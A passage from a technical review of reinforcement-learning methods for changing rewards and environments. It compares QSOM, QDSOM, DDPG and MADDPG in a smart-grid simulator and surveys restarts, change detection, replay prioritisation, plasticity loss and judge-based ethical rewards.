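The three rewards are weighted equally but do not have equal influence. If a household in the small grid goes from no comfort to full comfort while the other 25 buildings are fully comfortable, its comfort reward rises by 1 but its equity reward by only about 0.04. If the others take 300 kWh and the supply is 270 kWh, drawing 2.5 kWh lowers the household's over-consumption reward by less than 0.01.

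At QSOM's temperature of 0.4, such small differences in equity or over-consumption would leave the household choosing almost at random among its nine actions. The household therefore has little reason to change its behavior at step 2,000, but it has a clear reason at step 6,000, when comfort is added. The school has much more influence on over-consumption because it can draw much more energy.

### DDPG, MADDPG and the design of the tests

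The first comparison algorithm was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which handles continuous actions with two neural networks. The actor network turns an observation into an action. The critic network estimates the long-run reward of that action, much as a Q-table does, and the algorithm adjusts the actor to produce actions with higher estimates. The actor's policy is deterministic, so the algorithm adds random noise to explore.

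DDPG learns from batches of stored experience and calculates its targets with slowly changing copies of its networks. In the version that Chaput and colleagues tuned, each update moves these copies 0.05% of the way towards the current networks. With one update per step, the copies would need nearly 1,400 steps, or about 58 simulated days, to close half the gap between them and the current networks. Updating the copies this gradually makes learning more stable but could slow adaptation.

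MADDPG extends DDPG to several agents. A central critic uses every agent's observations, actions and rewards during training, while each actor uses only its own agent's observations. Chaput and colleagues included MADDPG to see how much performance an algorithm might gain by sharing data. Developers normally freeze the networks after training, but Chaput and colleagues do not say whether they froze them during the tests.

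The tuned MADDPG can store 50,000 experiences, so it would never need to discard any in a run of 10,000 steps. At step 4,000, half of its stored rewards would therefore come from before the first change.

Chaput and colleagues used seven reward functions: the three basic rewards, two fixed combinations of over-consumption and comfort, and the two scripted changes. Combined with two versions of the needs and two grid sizes, these made 28 cases. They ran each of the four algorithms ten times per case, for a total of 1,120 runs. They published scores for every reward function except comfort alone.

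A run's score is the reward for the neighbourhood as a whole, averaged over all steps. For the equity reward, for example, the score is the average equity of all the buildings, not the average of the agents' individual rewards.

### Scores when the reward changes

These are the average scores with two changes of reward.

| Needs and grid | QSOM | QDSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, small | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
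| Daily, medium | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Annual, small | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Annual, medium | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

QSOM did significantly better than DDPG in 20 of the 24 published cases, than QDSOM in 23 and than MADDPG in all 24. Some of these differences are tiny. On equity in the medium grid, for example, QSOM and DDPG both score 1.00 after rounding, yet the difference is highly significant.

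QSOM's lead over DDPG was generally larger when the reward changed. With a fixed reward, QSOM led by at most 0.05 in 15 of 16 cases. With one or two changes of reward, it led by 0.06 to 0.12 in all eight cases. This comparison is more useful for judging adaptation than QSOM's overall lead, which might only mean that QSOM is better at this task.

QDSOM provides stronger evidence. It was not significantly better than DDPG in any of the 16 cases with a fixed reward, but it was significantly better in all four cases where the reward changed twice. In the medium grid with daily needs, QDSOM scored 0.70 on over-consumption and DDPG scored 0.90. When the reward changed twice, QDSOM scored 0.84 and DDPG scored 0.79. Both patterns are what we would expect if QSOM and QDSOM adapted better than DDPG.

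MADDPG's low scores show little about adaptation, because it scored only 0.53 to 0.56 even on equity alone, where the reward did not change and the other algorithms scored at least 0.99. It seems to have performed poorly in this simulator for other reasons, so its results can't show what sharing data would achieve in general.

Chaput and colleagues tuned all four algorithms on the small grid with annual needs and two changes of reward, which was also one of the cases they later used for comparison. Each algorithm had a similar chance to fit that case, but the scores there are a less reliable guide to performance in new conditions. The lead also appeared in the other three settings, so tuning on this case can't fully explain it.

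### Scores when the seasons change

The over-consumption reward stays the same throughout a run, so comparing daily and annual needs shows the effect of the seasons more directly.

| Grid and needs | QSOM | QDSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, daily | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Small, annual | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Medium, daily | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Medium, annual | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

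QSOM's apparent resistance to seasonal change depends heavily on the size of the grid. In the small grid, the seasons lowered DDPG's score by 0.19 but QSOM's by only 0.01. In the medium grid, they lowered DDPG's score by 0.12 and QSOM's by 0.09, and the two scores with annual needs did not differ significantly.

DDPG's result in the small grid also varied a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.14 compared with 0.05 for QSOM. The school's size may have contributed, because the school's agent could cause most of the over-consumption if it learned badly.

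The fixed combinations of over-consumption and comfort also show no clear advantage for either algorithm. On the weighted sum (0.8 for over-consumption and 0.2 for comfort), the seasons lowered both algorithms' scores by 0.02 in the small grid, and lowered QSOM's by 0.04 and DDPG's by 0.05 in the medium grid. When the two rewards were multiplied instead, the algorithms' losses again differed by no more than 0.01. Overall, these tests provide little evidence that QSOM copes better with seasons than DDPG.

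Even a clear advantage would have more than one explanation. Annual needs are not only seasonal but also more varied, so an algorithm that adapts quickly could still lose points because it represents varied situations poorly. And if the available energy reveals the season, an agent may score well because it has learned a policy that takes the season into account, rather than because it relearns when the season changes.

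### Could a fixed policy have scored as well?

Suppose every building always consumes exactly what it needs from the local grid. Comfort and equity are then both 1. With the open-source version's default supply of 80% to 120% of need, the buildings over-consume in about half of all hours, and on average 5% of what they take is over-consumption. The over-consumption score is therefore 0.95. In a run of 10,000 steps with two changes of reward, the total score would be

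0.2 × 0.95 + 0.4 × (0.95 + 1) / 2 + 0.4 × (0.95 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.97

This fixed policy would beat all the algorithms, although it never responds to changes in reward. Chaput and colleagues say that energy was scarce most of the time in their simulation, so the original supply may have been lower. ethicsai's *Source code for smartgrid.util.available_energy* includes a scarcer setting that supplies 60% to 80% of need. With that supply, the same policy would score 0.70 for over-consumption and 0.84 in total, which is still higher than any of DDPG's scores with two changes and equal to QDSOM's in two of the four settings.

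The agents could not follow this policy exactly, because they do not observe their building's need. But with daily needs, the need depends only on the hour, so they could learn a close approximation of the policy. With annual needs, they could estimate the need from the hour and the available energy. An agent could therefore score highly by learning a good general policy early and hardly changing it afterwards.

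This could also explain why QDSOM overtook DDPG when the reward changed. If QDSOM's agents drew more energy from the start, they would over-consume more but might do better once the reward included equity and comfort. QDSOM did not beat DDPG on the fixed combinations of over-consumption and comfort, which is evidence against this explanation, but those combinations left out equity.

Scores for whole runs also don't measure how quickly an agent recovers. If an agent lost 0.3 per step for 500 steps after a change, its score over 10,000 steps would fall by only 0.015. QSOM's lead of 0.12 over DDPG in the small grid with annual needs is eight times that, so QSOM probably performed better over much of the run. Chaput and colleagues plotted a moving average of the agents' rewards for this case but did not report recovery times.

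They also did not compare QSOM with a copy frozen just before each change, or with a version whose learning rates and exploration shrink over time. The second comparison would show whether the constant settings were responsible. DDPG and MADDPG can't replace these controls because they differ from QSOM in almost every other respect.

### Limits and later versions

Chaput and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the algorithms only in this simulator, so QSOM's success could depend on the simulator's features. Scores were also slightly lower in the medium grid. The researchers suggest that agents might do better if they could communicate. For instance, an agent that usually charges its battery at 3 a.m. could wait an hour if a neighbour had an urgent need, although the agents' messages would have to protect users' privacy.

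*Learning behaviours* adds that the moral values in the reward functions are very simple. A building that consumed less than average yesterday might reasonably claim more today, but the equity reward depends only on current comfort. Scheirlinck and colleagues also warn that agents trained in the simulator could not be used in a real grid, because the simulator simplifies how grids work.

The open-source version includes an implementation of QSOM, so researchers could run stricter tests by adding the missing controls. They can also vary the energy supply. For example, they could let agents learn while energy is abundant and then make it scarce, which would test how the agents adapt to a change in the environment while the reward function stays the same.

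The reward changes scripted in ethicsai's *Source code for smartgrid.rewards.numeric.differentiated.adaptability* differ from those in the paper. One version starts with equity and adds over-consumption at step 2,000, reversing the published order. Another starts with equity and, at step 3,000, replaces it entirely with the weighted sum of over-consumption and comfort. This is closer to a society that abandons one norm for another, whereas the published tests only added goals to existing ones.

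Later work with the simulator changed how agents receive their rewards. Chaput's thesis replaced the numerical formulas with judging agents. ethicsai's *Argumentation-based reward functions* shows how to configure the simulator with a separate reward for each of its four moral values, including affordability.

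## Detecting change, forgetting old experience and reusing it

QSOM and QDSOM overwrite old experience at a constant rate, whether or not anything has changed. Many other methods respond to change. Some discard old data or explore more, which suits a permanent shift in social norms. Others store what the agent has learned, which is useful when conditions return, as they do each winter.

### Sliding windows and restarts

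An agent with a sliding window bases its estimates only on recent data, such as the last 50 days. Suppose the household agent has just spent its first 180-day summer making large draws, which score 1.0 in summer and 0.0 in winter. If it averages all its past rewards, the average for the large draw takes about 120 winter days to fall below 0.6, the summer score of a small draw. With a 50-day window, this takes about 20 days.

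After 50 days without a large draw, the window contains no data on that action, so the agent has to try it again. The agent loses 0.8 points on each test in winter, but testing is also how it discovers that summer has returned. A shorter window lets the agent detect both seasonal changes sooner but leaves fewer rewards to average, so the estimates are noisier. The best length depends on how often conditions change, which the designer has to guess.

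A restart discards everything the agent has learned at once. Mao and colleagues' first algorithm restarts on a schedule, and the number of restarts grows with the variation budget to the power 2/3. If the world changes eight times as much, the agent restarts four times as often. At each restart, the agent sets every entry in its Q-table to the most that any policy could earn. An action keeps this high value until the agent has tested it, so the agent tries every action again.

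Nonaka and colleagues considered full restarts wasteful, because the agent forgets everything and may restart while its policy is still good. Their partial restart raises each learned value only by the most that the true value can have changed. In a five-step episode with rewards of up to 1 per step, a full restart sets the values for the first step to 5. If the agent has learned a value of 0.5 and rewards can have changed by at most 0.3 in total, a partial restart sets that value to 0.8, so the agent has much less to unlearn.

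Their adaptive restart also chooses the moment. The agent records how long it took to learn at the beginning, and divides the remaining time into n windows of that length. It restarts if

r_C × n < r_L + r_B × (n − 1)

Here r_C is the reward in the latest window, r_L the reward in the first window, when the agent was still learning, and r_B the reward in the best window so far. Suppose these are 50, 40 and 100. With ten windows left, the agent would earn 500 by carrying on and 940 by restarting, so it restarts. With one window left, it would earn 50 by carrying on and 40 by restarting, so it carries on.

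Partial and adaptive restarts together reduced dynamic regret by 45% in an environment designed to make exploration difficult, with a sudden change every 1,001 episodes. But partial restarts require the designer to know how much the world can change. Only a loss of reward triggers an adaptive restart, so the agent would not restart when a ban on large draws is lifted. Unless the agent also resets r_B, it could restart repeatedly in winter, when even the best policy earns less than in summer.

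### Detecting a change

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, added a change detector to learning algorithms designed for stationary worlds. Their method works as follows:

1. In most episodes, the underlying algorithm acts and learns as usual.
2. At regular intervals, the agent acts at random for one episode. The results go only to the detector.
3. The detector keeps separate records for each combination of state, action and step. It tests whether the average reward, or the probability of any next state, has shifted.
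4. If any test finds a shift, the method resets the underlying algorithm and all the records.

Because of the random episodes, this detector could pick up that large draws had become acceptable, but the agent must keep making random draws, some of which may be unfair to the neighbours.

Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee dynamic regret below the order of √(S × A × H³ × N × T), where N is the number of sudden changes and T is the number of episodes. DARLING matches this limit, apart from logarithmic factors, without being given N. The proof of DARLING's bound assumes that changes are far enough apart to detect and that random actions reach every state often enough.

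They also found an error in Wei and Luo's analysis that they believe cannot be fixed. If they are right, the regret bounds given earlier for Wei and Luo's method have no valid proof. They calculated that the method's detector needs at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes before it can trigger, or about 40 quadrillion years at one episode a day.

In tests on ten benchmarks with 50,000 episodes each, DARLING collected more reward than every alternative, even with about 660 changes. But detection may not have been the reason. Gerogiannis and colleagues set the frequency of random episodes with a formula from their theorem. For a problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the printed formula gives only 11 random episodes in 50,000. Those episodes contain 55 steps, so the detector could hardly detect anything across the 125 combinations it monitors. In a problem of this size, DARLING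 would therefore be almost the same as its underlying algorithm without restarts.

### Exploring more after a change

An agent can also keep what it has learned and explore more for a while. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, studied algorithms that give the agent a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its policy is. The weight of this bonus, λ, plays much the same role as the temperature in QSOM. In their analysis, the cost of a given λ at each step is

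C₁ × ξ / λ + C₂ × λ

where ξ is how much the best policy has just changed, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the cost of adapting too slowly, and the second is the cost of unnecessary randomness. The total is smallest when λ = √(C₁ × ξ / C₂), so four times as much change calls for twice as large a λ.

The agent can't observe ξ, so Wang and colleagues used the gaps between the agent's value estimates and the targets those estimates are trained towards. These gaps tend to grow when a change makes old estimates wrong. The method takes the 90th percentile of the gaps in each batch of experience and raises λ when that percentile increases.

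They added the method to four algorithms and tested them on 12 simulated tasks, mostly in robotics. With soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, the average recovery time after sudden changes fell from 13.96% of the training run to 7.74%. With PPO it fell from 12.12% to 8.43%.

Some of the method's benefit was unrelated to change, since on one group of tasks it raised SAC's score by 24% when conditions stayed the same, compared with 30% when they changed suddenly. With the method, SAC's performance loss from sudden changes fell only from 33% to 30%, and PPO's rose from 25% to 27%. The recovery times are better evidence that the method helps agents adapt.

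Gaps between estimates and targets can also grow because rewards are noisy or the agent has reached an unfamiliar state. The agent observes these gaps only for actions it takes, so it may overlook a lifted ban. Extra exploration has a further drawback when norms tighten, because the agent acts more randomly just as people become less tolerant of unfair draws.

### Old experience in a replay buffer

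Many algorithms, including DDPG and SAC, store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it. Each entry records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. After a change, the agent continues to learn from entries recorded under the old conditions. Duan and colleagues changed the conditions halfway through runs of up to a million steps, with buffers that could hold a million entries. In the longest runs, 83% of the entries still came from before the change 100,000 steps after it.

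Prioritised replay, a common refinement, makes the problem worse. It favours entries whose targets differ most from the agent's current estimates, since the agent seems likely to learn most from them. Suppose the household agent has lowered its estimate for a large draw to 0.1 in winter. This estimate differs by 0.9 from a summer entry with a reward of 1.0, but by only 0.1 from a winter entry with a reward of 0.0. If the chance of replay is proportional to this difference, the agent replays each summer entry nine times as often as each winter entry, which pushes the estimate back up.

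Duan and colleagues' method, DEER, first looks for a change. It trains a small neural network to tell the agent's latest rewards from those just before them. If the network can do this well, conditions have probably changed. DEER then estimates how much the change altered the value of each action in each state, a difference I'll write as d. An entry from before the change gets the priority

p = 2 / (1 + exp(|d|))

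so it keeps full priority if d = 0, about 0.54 if d = 1 and about 0.09 if d = 3. Among newer entries, DEER at first favours those with a large d, which show what is different. Once rewards settle, it favours those with large errors, as prioritised replay does.

On a simulated running robot, DEER and four alternatives scored about the same when nothing changed. After the most extreme change in friction and joint damping, DEER had an average score of 9,856 over the next 100,000 steps, compared with 8,044 for the best alternative and 5,204 for prioritised replay. Across the four robots tested, it scored 11.54% higher than the best alternative.

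The formula depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, a difference of 0.3 becomes 3, and the priority falls from 0.85 to 0.09 although the task is the same. DEER can also misclassify the agent's own improvement as a change in the world, since both alter the agent's rewards.

DEER's priorities also handle recurring seasons poorly because they depend on the state and the action, not on when the agent collected the entry. When winter begins, the value of a large draw drops, so DEER gives a low priority to every old entry about large draws, including those from last winter, which are correct again.

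### Storing models and inferring the context

da Silva, Basso and colleagues (2006), in *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection*, presented an early way to reuse such knowledge, called RL-CD. The agent keeps several models of its environment, each of which predicts rewards and next states. It compares their predictions with what happens, uses the model that currently predicts best, and builds a new one if none predicts well enough.

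A household agent with a summer model and a winter model could switch to the winter model after one day of winter, or after a few more if rewards are noisy. The designer has to decide how bad the predictions must be before the agent builds a new model. If the threshold is too strict, the agent builds a separate model for an unusually cold week, and if it is too lenient, the agent uses one model for both autumn and winter. Newer methods take the same approach, including one from 2025 by Chartouny, Khamassi and Girard that looks back to locate the change. Wang and colleagues note that such methods can locate sudden changes precisely but often need a lot of computation.

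Conditions such as temperature vary continuously, so a fixed list of models may not describe them well. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, described the hidden context with a set of continuous numbers, z, instead. Their algorithm, LILAC, has three parts:

- An inference network estimates z from everything that happened in an episode.
- A second network learns how z changes from one episode to the next and predicts its next value.
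- The policy receives the predicted z as an extra input, so one policy can behave differently in different conditions.

LILAC also uses a replay buffer, but it infers a separate z for each stored episode. The agent can then learn what to do in summer from summer episodes, which should not distort what it learns about winter.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target it could not observe. Between episodes, the target moved around a circle of radius 0.1. An arm that ignores this movement does best by waiting at the centre, always 0.1 away from the target. SAC, which learned from all past episodes without inferring a context, settled on an averaged behaviour, while LILAC learned to predict the target's position. LILAC did about equally well whether the target circled once in about 31 episodes or in eight. It did somewhat better when the target stayed still, probably because its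 predictions of the moving target were imprecise.

LILAC assumes that conditions change only between episodes. If an episode lasts a day, the agent keeps the same z from morning to night, even if a shortage begins at noon. LILAC also assumes that past changes help predict future ones, as they did with the circling target.

### Forecasting the next conditions

Apart from LILAC, the methods described so far respond only after conditions have changed. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) proposes choosing the policy with the best forecast performance. Its algorithm, Prognosticator, estimates how well a candidate policy would have done in each past episode, fits a curve to these estimates and extends the curve into the future. It then adjusts the policy to raise the forecast.

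The agent usually followed a different policy in the past, so the algorithm has to reweight the old rewards. If the agent made a small draw with probability 0.25, and the candidate policy would have made it with probability 0.75, the reward from that draw counts three times.

Suppose policy A would have scored 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the last three episodes, and policy B 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Policy A was better every time, but a straight line fitted to each policy's scores predicts 0.5 for A in the next episode and 0.6 for B. This forecast is a weighted sum of the three scores, with weights of −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3 from oldest to newest. Because the oldest score has a negative weight, a low score there raises a policy's forecast by making the later scores look like part of an upward trend. Sliding windows and averages never use negative weights, so an agent using them would choose A.

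For periodic changes, Chandak and colleagues fitted waves instead of straight lines. They tested this on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests followed seasonal cycles. All the methods did about equally well when interests stayed the same. As the cycles became faster, regret rose less for Prognosticator than for an agent that used only the latest data or one that weighted all past data equally, both of which saw regret rise quickly.

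The reweighted rewards can vary a lot, which makes the forecast unreliable. In a simulated diabetes treatment with continuous insulin doses, the basic version did no better than the agent that weighted all data equally, although a version whose weights varied less did well. The method also assumes that every policy's performance changes smoothly, so a reward function that switches at a fixed step violates this assumption.

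Other methods forecast how the environment will change. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent that observes a noisy measure of current conditions, predicts the next value and prepares a policy for the conditions it expects. *Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (2024) uses forecasts of rewards and transitions to plan several steps ahead. The agent takes the first step of the plan, then plans again. A household that must store fuel before winter needs this kind of foresight.

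### Networks that become slow to learn

Besides forgetting, neural networks can have the opposite problem, called loss of plasticity, in which long training leaves them slow to learn anything new. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training can't improve it as effectively as it would improve a freshly initialised one.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed that standard methods gradually lose plasticity until they learn no better than a shallow network. They found this in image classification and reinforcement learning, with many kinds of networks and learning algorithms. An agent could therefore adapt well to its first few changes and badly to later ones, which a test with only one or two scripted changes would miss.

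According to *AltNet*, the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown. One common remedy targets units that contribute little or have stopped responding to inputs. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), which tested networks on thousands of classification tasks in a row, proposed continual backpropagation. This method trains the network as usual but keeps resetting a small selection of units to new starting values. The network regains units that can learn and keeps most of what it knows. A full restart also restores plasticity, but it erases everything the agent has learned.

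In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that the amount of random variation in a PPO agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. A method that adjusts exploration after each change may therefore also affect how well the agent can learn later.

Q-tables do not have this problem. With a constant learning rate, an entry moves towards a new target just as quickly after a million updates as after ten. This gives QSOM an advantage over DDPG in very long runs, though Chaput and colleagues' tests were probably too short to show it.

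### A recurring winter and a lasting shift in mores

The table compares how these methods would handle a winter that returns every year and a permanent shift in ethical norms, assuming the agent can't observe the date.

| Method | When winter returns | After a lasting shift in mores |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Relearns winter if the window is shorter than the summer | Adapts as old data leave the window |
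| Detection and restart | Starts from scratch every season | Suits a sudden shift, but also discards what the agent knows about the seasons |
| More exploration | Finds the winter policy sooner, but has to find it again each year | Adapts sooner, with more random actions on the way |
| DEER | Neglects last winter's data where values have changed | Favours old data that the shift did not affect |
| Stored models | Recognises winter within days | Has to build a new model |
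| LILAC | Can predict winter if it has seen enough cycles | Has no experience of the new norms to draw on |
| Forecasting | Can prepare in advance if the change is smooth | Can follow a gradual shift but not a sudden one |

An agent that forgets old data loses information that becomes useful again when winter returns. After a lasting shift in norms, however, the agent faces conditions it has not met before, so its stored models do not fit them and can be harmful. If a few noisy rewards happen to match the old norms, the agent may switch back to conduct that people no longer accept. Deleting the old model prevents this, but the agent then has to relearn the old norms from scratch if they return.

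Real agents may face both seasonal change and shifts in social norms, and the two then interact. Suppose norms tighten in July, and an agent with stored policies relearns how to behave in summer. In January it recognises winter and brings back last winter's policy, which it learned under the old norms. The agent would then violate the new norms six months after it seemed to have adapted to them, and a test that ended in the autumn would not detect the failure.

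One remedy is to store what the agent knows about the world separately from how it scores actions. A shift in ethical norms changes the reward but not the consequences of an action, so old records of states, actions and next states are still correct. If the designer has written the new reward function as a formula, a program can use it to rescore every entry in the replay buffer. The agent can then relearn its winter behaviour in July. Rescoring doesn't work when the season changes, because the same actions then have different consequences. It also fails if the new reward depends on something the agent never recorded, such as whether its energy came from a gas generator.

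Rescoring also removes the need for detection, because the designer knows when the reward function changed. Detection is still necessary if the rewards come from people whose standards shift unannounced. The agent can then learn only from their new reactions, and the old entries keep their outdated scores until someone judges them again.

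## Changing an agent's values through judging agents and adjustable weights

In the energy-grid tests, changing the reward meant replacing one formula with another. Chaput's thesis also presents a more flexible method, in the chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, where the reward comes from separate programs called judging agents. Each judging agent scores every learning agent's actions against one moral value, and a final step combines the scores into one reward. People can add, remove or edit a judging agent while the learning agents keep learning.

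Another approach keeps the scores as they are and changes how much each value counts. An agent that has learned about each value separately can respond to new weights at once, but only for values it already knows. A new judge can introduce any value that a designer can write down as rules, but the agents then need time to relearn.

### Logic rules in LAJIMA

Chaput's simulated grid has four judges. They stand for security of supply (meeting the building's own needs), affordability, inclusiveness (equal comfort across the neighbourhood) and environmental sustainability, which discourages trading with the national grid. In the first version, LAJIMA (Logic-based Agents for JudgIng Morally-embedded Actions), the judges use logic rules:

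1. A judge turns the learning agent's observations and action into beliefs. If a household that can consume up to 2,500 Wh chooses 0.78 of its maximum, the judge records a consumption of 1,950 Wh.
2. The judge's rules mark each of the six parts of the action as moral, immoral or neutral. One sustainability rule, for example, marks buying up to 100 W from the national grid as moral and buying more as immoral.
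3. The judge's score is the number of moral marks divided by the number of moral and immoral marks. If every mark is neutral, the score is 0.5.
4. The learning agent's reward is the average of the judges' scores.

The chapter gives an example with two judges and a three-part action. The first judge marks the parts moral, neutral and neutral, so its score is 1 / (1 + 0) = 1. The second marks them immoral, immoral and moral, so its score is 1 / (1 + 2) = 1/3. The reward is the average, 2/3.

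Because neutral marks don't count, a rule matters less when its judge gives many other non-neutral marks. With four judges, changing one mark from immoral to moral raises the reward by 1/4 if it is that judge's only non-neutral mark, but by 1/24 if all six of the judge's marks are non-neutral. A rule also matters less when more judges are active. Affordability determines the whole reward when its judge is alone, but only a quarter of it when all four are active.

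The average also gives each value the same weight in every situation. In *Apprentissage de comportements éthiques multi-valeurs par combinaison d'agents juges symboliques*, Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2023) give the example of a hospital critically short of energy. The sustainability judge would penalise it for buying from the national grid, although its need for energy should probably take priority. They suggest adding a "meta-judge" that sets the reward according to the situation.

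### Arguments in AJAR

In the second version, AJAR (Argumentation-based Judging Agents for ethical Reinforcement learning), each judge has a graph of arguments, some of which attack others. An argument can be for the action (a pro), against it (a con), or neither.

The judge first discards every argument that doesn't apply. If a household consumed 27% more than average, the arguments "more than 10% above average" and "more than 20% above average" stay, but "more than 30% above average" goes. The judge then accepts every argument that no remaining argument attacks, removes those that the accepted ones attack, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. It bases its judgment only on the accepted arguments.

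Suppose the argument "consumed more than the average" attacks the pro "did not consume too much", and the argument "had been short of energy for several steps" attacks the one about the average. If all three apply, the judge accepts the argument about the shortage. This removes the argument about the average, so the pro remains. If the household had not been short of energy, it would lose the pro.

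Designers can use attacks to correct a judge without rewriting it. An agent might learn to hoard energy in one hour so it can give it away in the next and earn praise for generosity. To stop this, a designer can add the argument "hoarded energy in the previous hour", which attacks "gave energy".

The judge then turns the numbers of surviving pros (p) and cons (c) into a score. The table compares four of the five formulas Chaput tested, for a graph with four possible pros and four possible cons.

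| Surviving arguments | Share of pros: p / (p + c) | Difference: p/4 − c/4 | Gradual: 0.5 + p/8 − c/8 | Offset: (1 + p) / (1 + c), at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pros | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 pros | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2 pros, 2 cons | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 cons | 0 | −0.75 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 cons | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 |

When an agent is scored by its share of pros, going from three pros to four does not raise its score. The offset formula is even more lenient, because it gives the maximum score whenever there are at least as many pros as cons.

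The fifth formula is (p² − c²) / m, where m is the largest number of pros and cons that have survived together so far. Two pros and no cons score 2 when m is 2, but 1 after m rises to 4. The reward for the same conduct can therefore change during a run even if nobody's values change.

### Combining the judges

Averaging the judges' scores can hide a neglected value, because scores of 1 and 0 give the same reward as 0.5 and 0.5. Using the lowest score as the reward prevents this. If inclusiveness scores 1 and sustainability 0.2, the reward is 0.2, and the agent can raise it only by improving sustainability.

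However, the minimum can get stuck. Suppose a new judge has a badly designed graph and never gives a score above 0.2. As long as the other values score above 0.2, they don't affect the agent's reward. A stuck score is less harmful in an average, where it lowers every reward by the same amount and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

Chaput's remedy was to pick one judge's score at random as the reward, with probability proportional to 1 minus the score. Scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 have a 75%, 17% and 8% chance of being picked. This makes rewards noisier, and the formula fails if every score is 1 because it divides by zero.

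It also creates a perverse incentive. Suppose there are two judges, and one always gives a score of 0.2. If the agent raises the other score to 1, the formula never picks that score, so the reward is always 0.2. The expected reward peaks at about 0.34, when the other score is about 0.67. An agent that maximises its expected reward would therefore keep the second score near 0.67 instead of serving that value fully.

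### Switching judges on and off

To test adaptation, Chaput switched judges on or off during the runs:

| Steps | Judges when adding | Judges when removing |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,999 | Affordability | All four |
| 2,000–3,999 | Affordability, sustainability | Affordability, inclusiveness, supply |
| 4,000–5,999 | Affordability, sustainability, inclusiveness | Affordability, supply |
| 6,000 onwards | All four | Affordability |

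In other runs, all four judges were active throughout. For LAJIMA, Chaput also tested each judge on its own. Each case had ten runs.

With AJAR, agents scored above 0.9 in every scenario, whichever formulas Chaput used. The scores with the difference formula are the most impressive, because that formula gives more than 0.9 only if nearly all the pros and hardly any cons survive. With LAJIMA, agents scored nearly 1 when only affordability or security of supply counted, but about 0.5 when only inclusiveness did. An action the judge considers entirely neutral also scores 0.5, so this result is weak evidence that the agents learned to be inclusive.

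The two versions differed in the content of their rules and in the information their judges had, so the gap between them doesn't show that arguments work better than logic rules. LAJIMA's judges had only the observations of the agent they were judging, whereas AJAR's judges could compare that agent with every other building. Comparing buildings makes judgements more accurate but requires more data about each household.

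QDSOM scored higher than QSOM in most AJAR runs, although QSOM had beaten it in 23 of the 24 published cases with numerical rewards. The better algorithm therefore seems to depend on the reward function. Chaput did not retune either algorithm for the new rewards or compare them with DDPG or MADDPG, because the aim was only to show that agents could learn from judges.

Like the scores in the earlier tests, these scores are limited as evidence of adaptation because there are no recovery times and no frozen copies for comparison. Removing judges is also an easy test, because an agent that already satisfies all four values can keep its policy when only affordability is left. Adding sustainability to affordability may not require much change either, since both discourage buying from the national grid. Chaput argues that removing one value and adding another amounts to replacing the first, but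 no run did both.

The journal article on LAJIMA shows how rewards changed over 20 runs of 10,000 steps. With all four judges active from the start, the average reward rose at first but fell towards the end, largely because of inclusiveness. Chaput and colleagues could not tell whether the learning algorithm or the rules caused the fall. The season may also have contributed, because these runs used annual energy needs and, if they began in January, the last 3,000 steps ran from mid-October to late February.

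When the judges joined one at a time, the agents still learned to act more sustainably, and they did better on inclusiveness than when all the judges were active from the start. Introducing values gradually may therefore help, but the difference was small.

### Coarse thresholds

Judges that rely on thresholds can miss improvements. Suppose a judge marks consumption as moral if it is no more than 10% above average. A household that cuts consumption from 20% above average to 12% gets no credit, so its agent gets no signal that the cut was an improvement. A mathematical formula could reward every small reduction.

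This could slow adaptation after a shift in mores. If a neighbourhood tightens the limit from 20% to 10%, a designer only has to edit one number. But an agent at 18% then loses its moral mark and regains it only if random exploration takes it below 10%.

AJAR's judges can use several thresholds. If the arguments have thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, an agent that goes from 27% to 18% removes one con, but going from 18% to 12% still makes no difference. Chaput also suggests fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth, or weighted arguments, where an attack can weaken an argument without removing it.

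### Policies for changing weights

The judges' combined score doesn't show which values the agent's action served. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent instead receives a separate reward for each value and learns to estimate the long-run reward for each. It multiplies these estimates by the current weights, adds them up and chooses the action with the highest total. When social norms shift, people can change the weights without changing what the agent has learned.

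There are infinitely many possible weights, but a few policies may be enough for all of them. In the earlier example of the evening shortage, drawing 1, 2 or 3 kWh scored 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 for comfort and 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 for fairness. If fairness has weight w and comfort 1 − w, the best draw is:

- 3 kWh if w is below 0.375
- 2 kWh if w is between 0.375 and about 0.67
- 1 kWh if w is above about 0.67

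An agent that has stored these three policies can respond immediately if the weight of fairness rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

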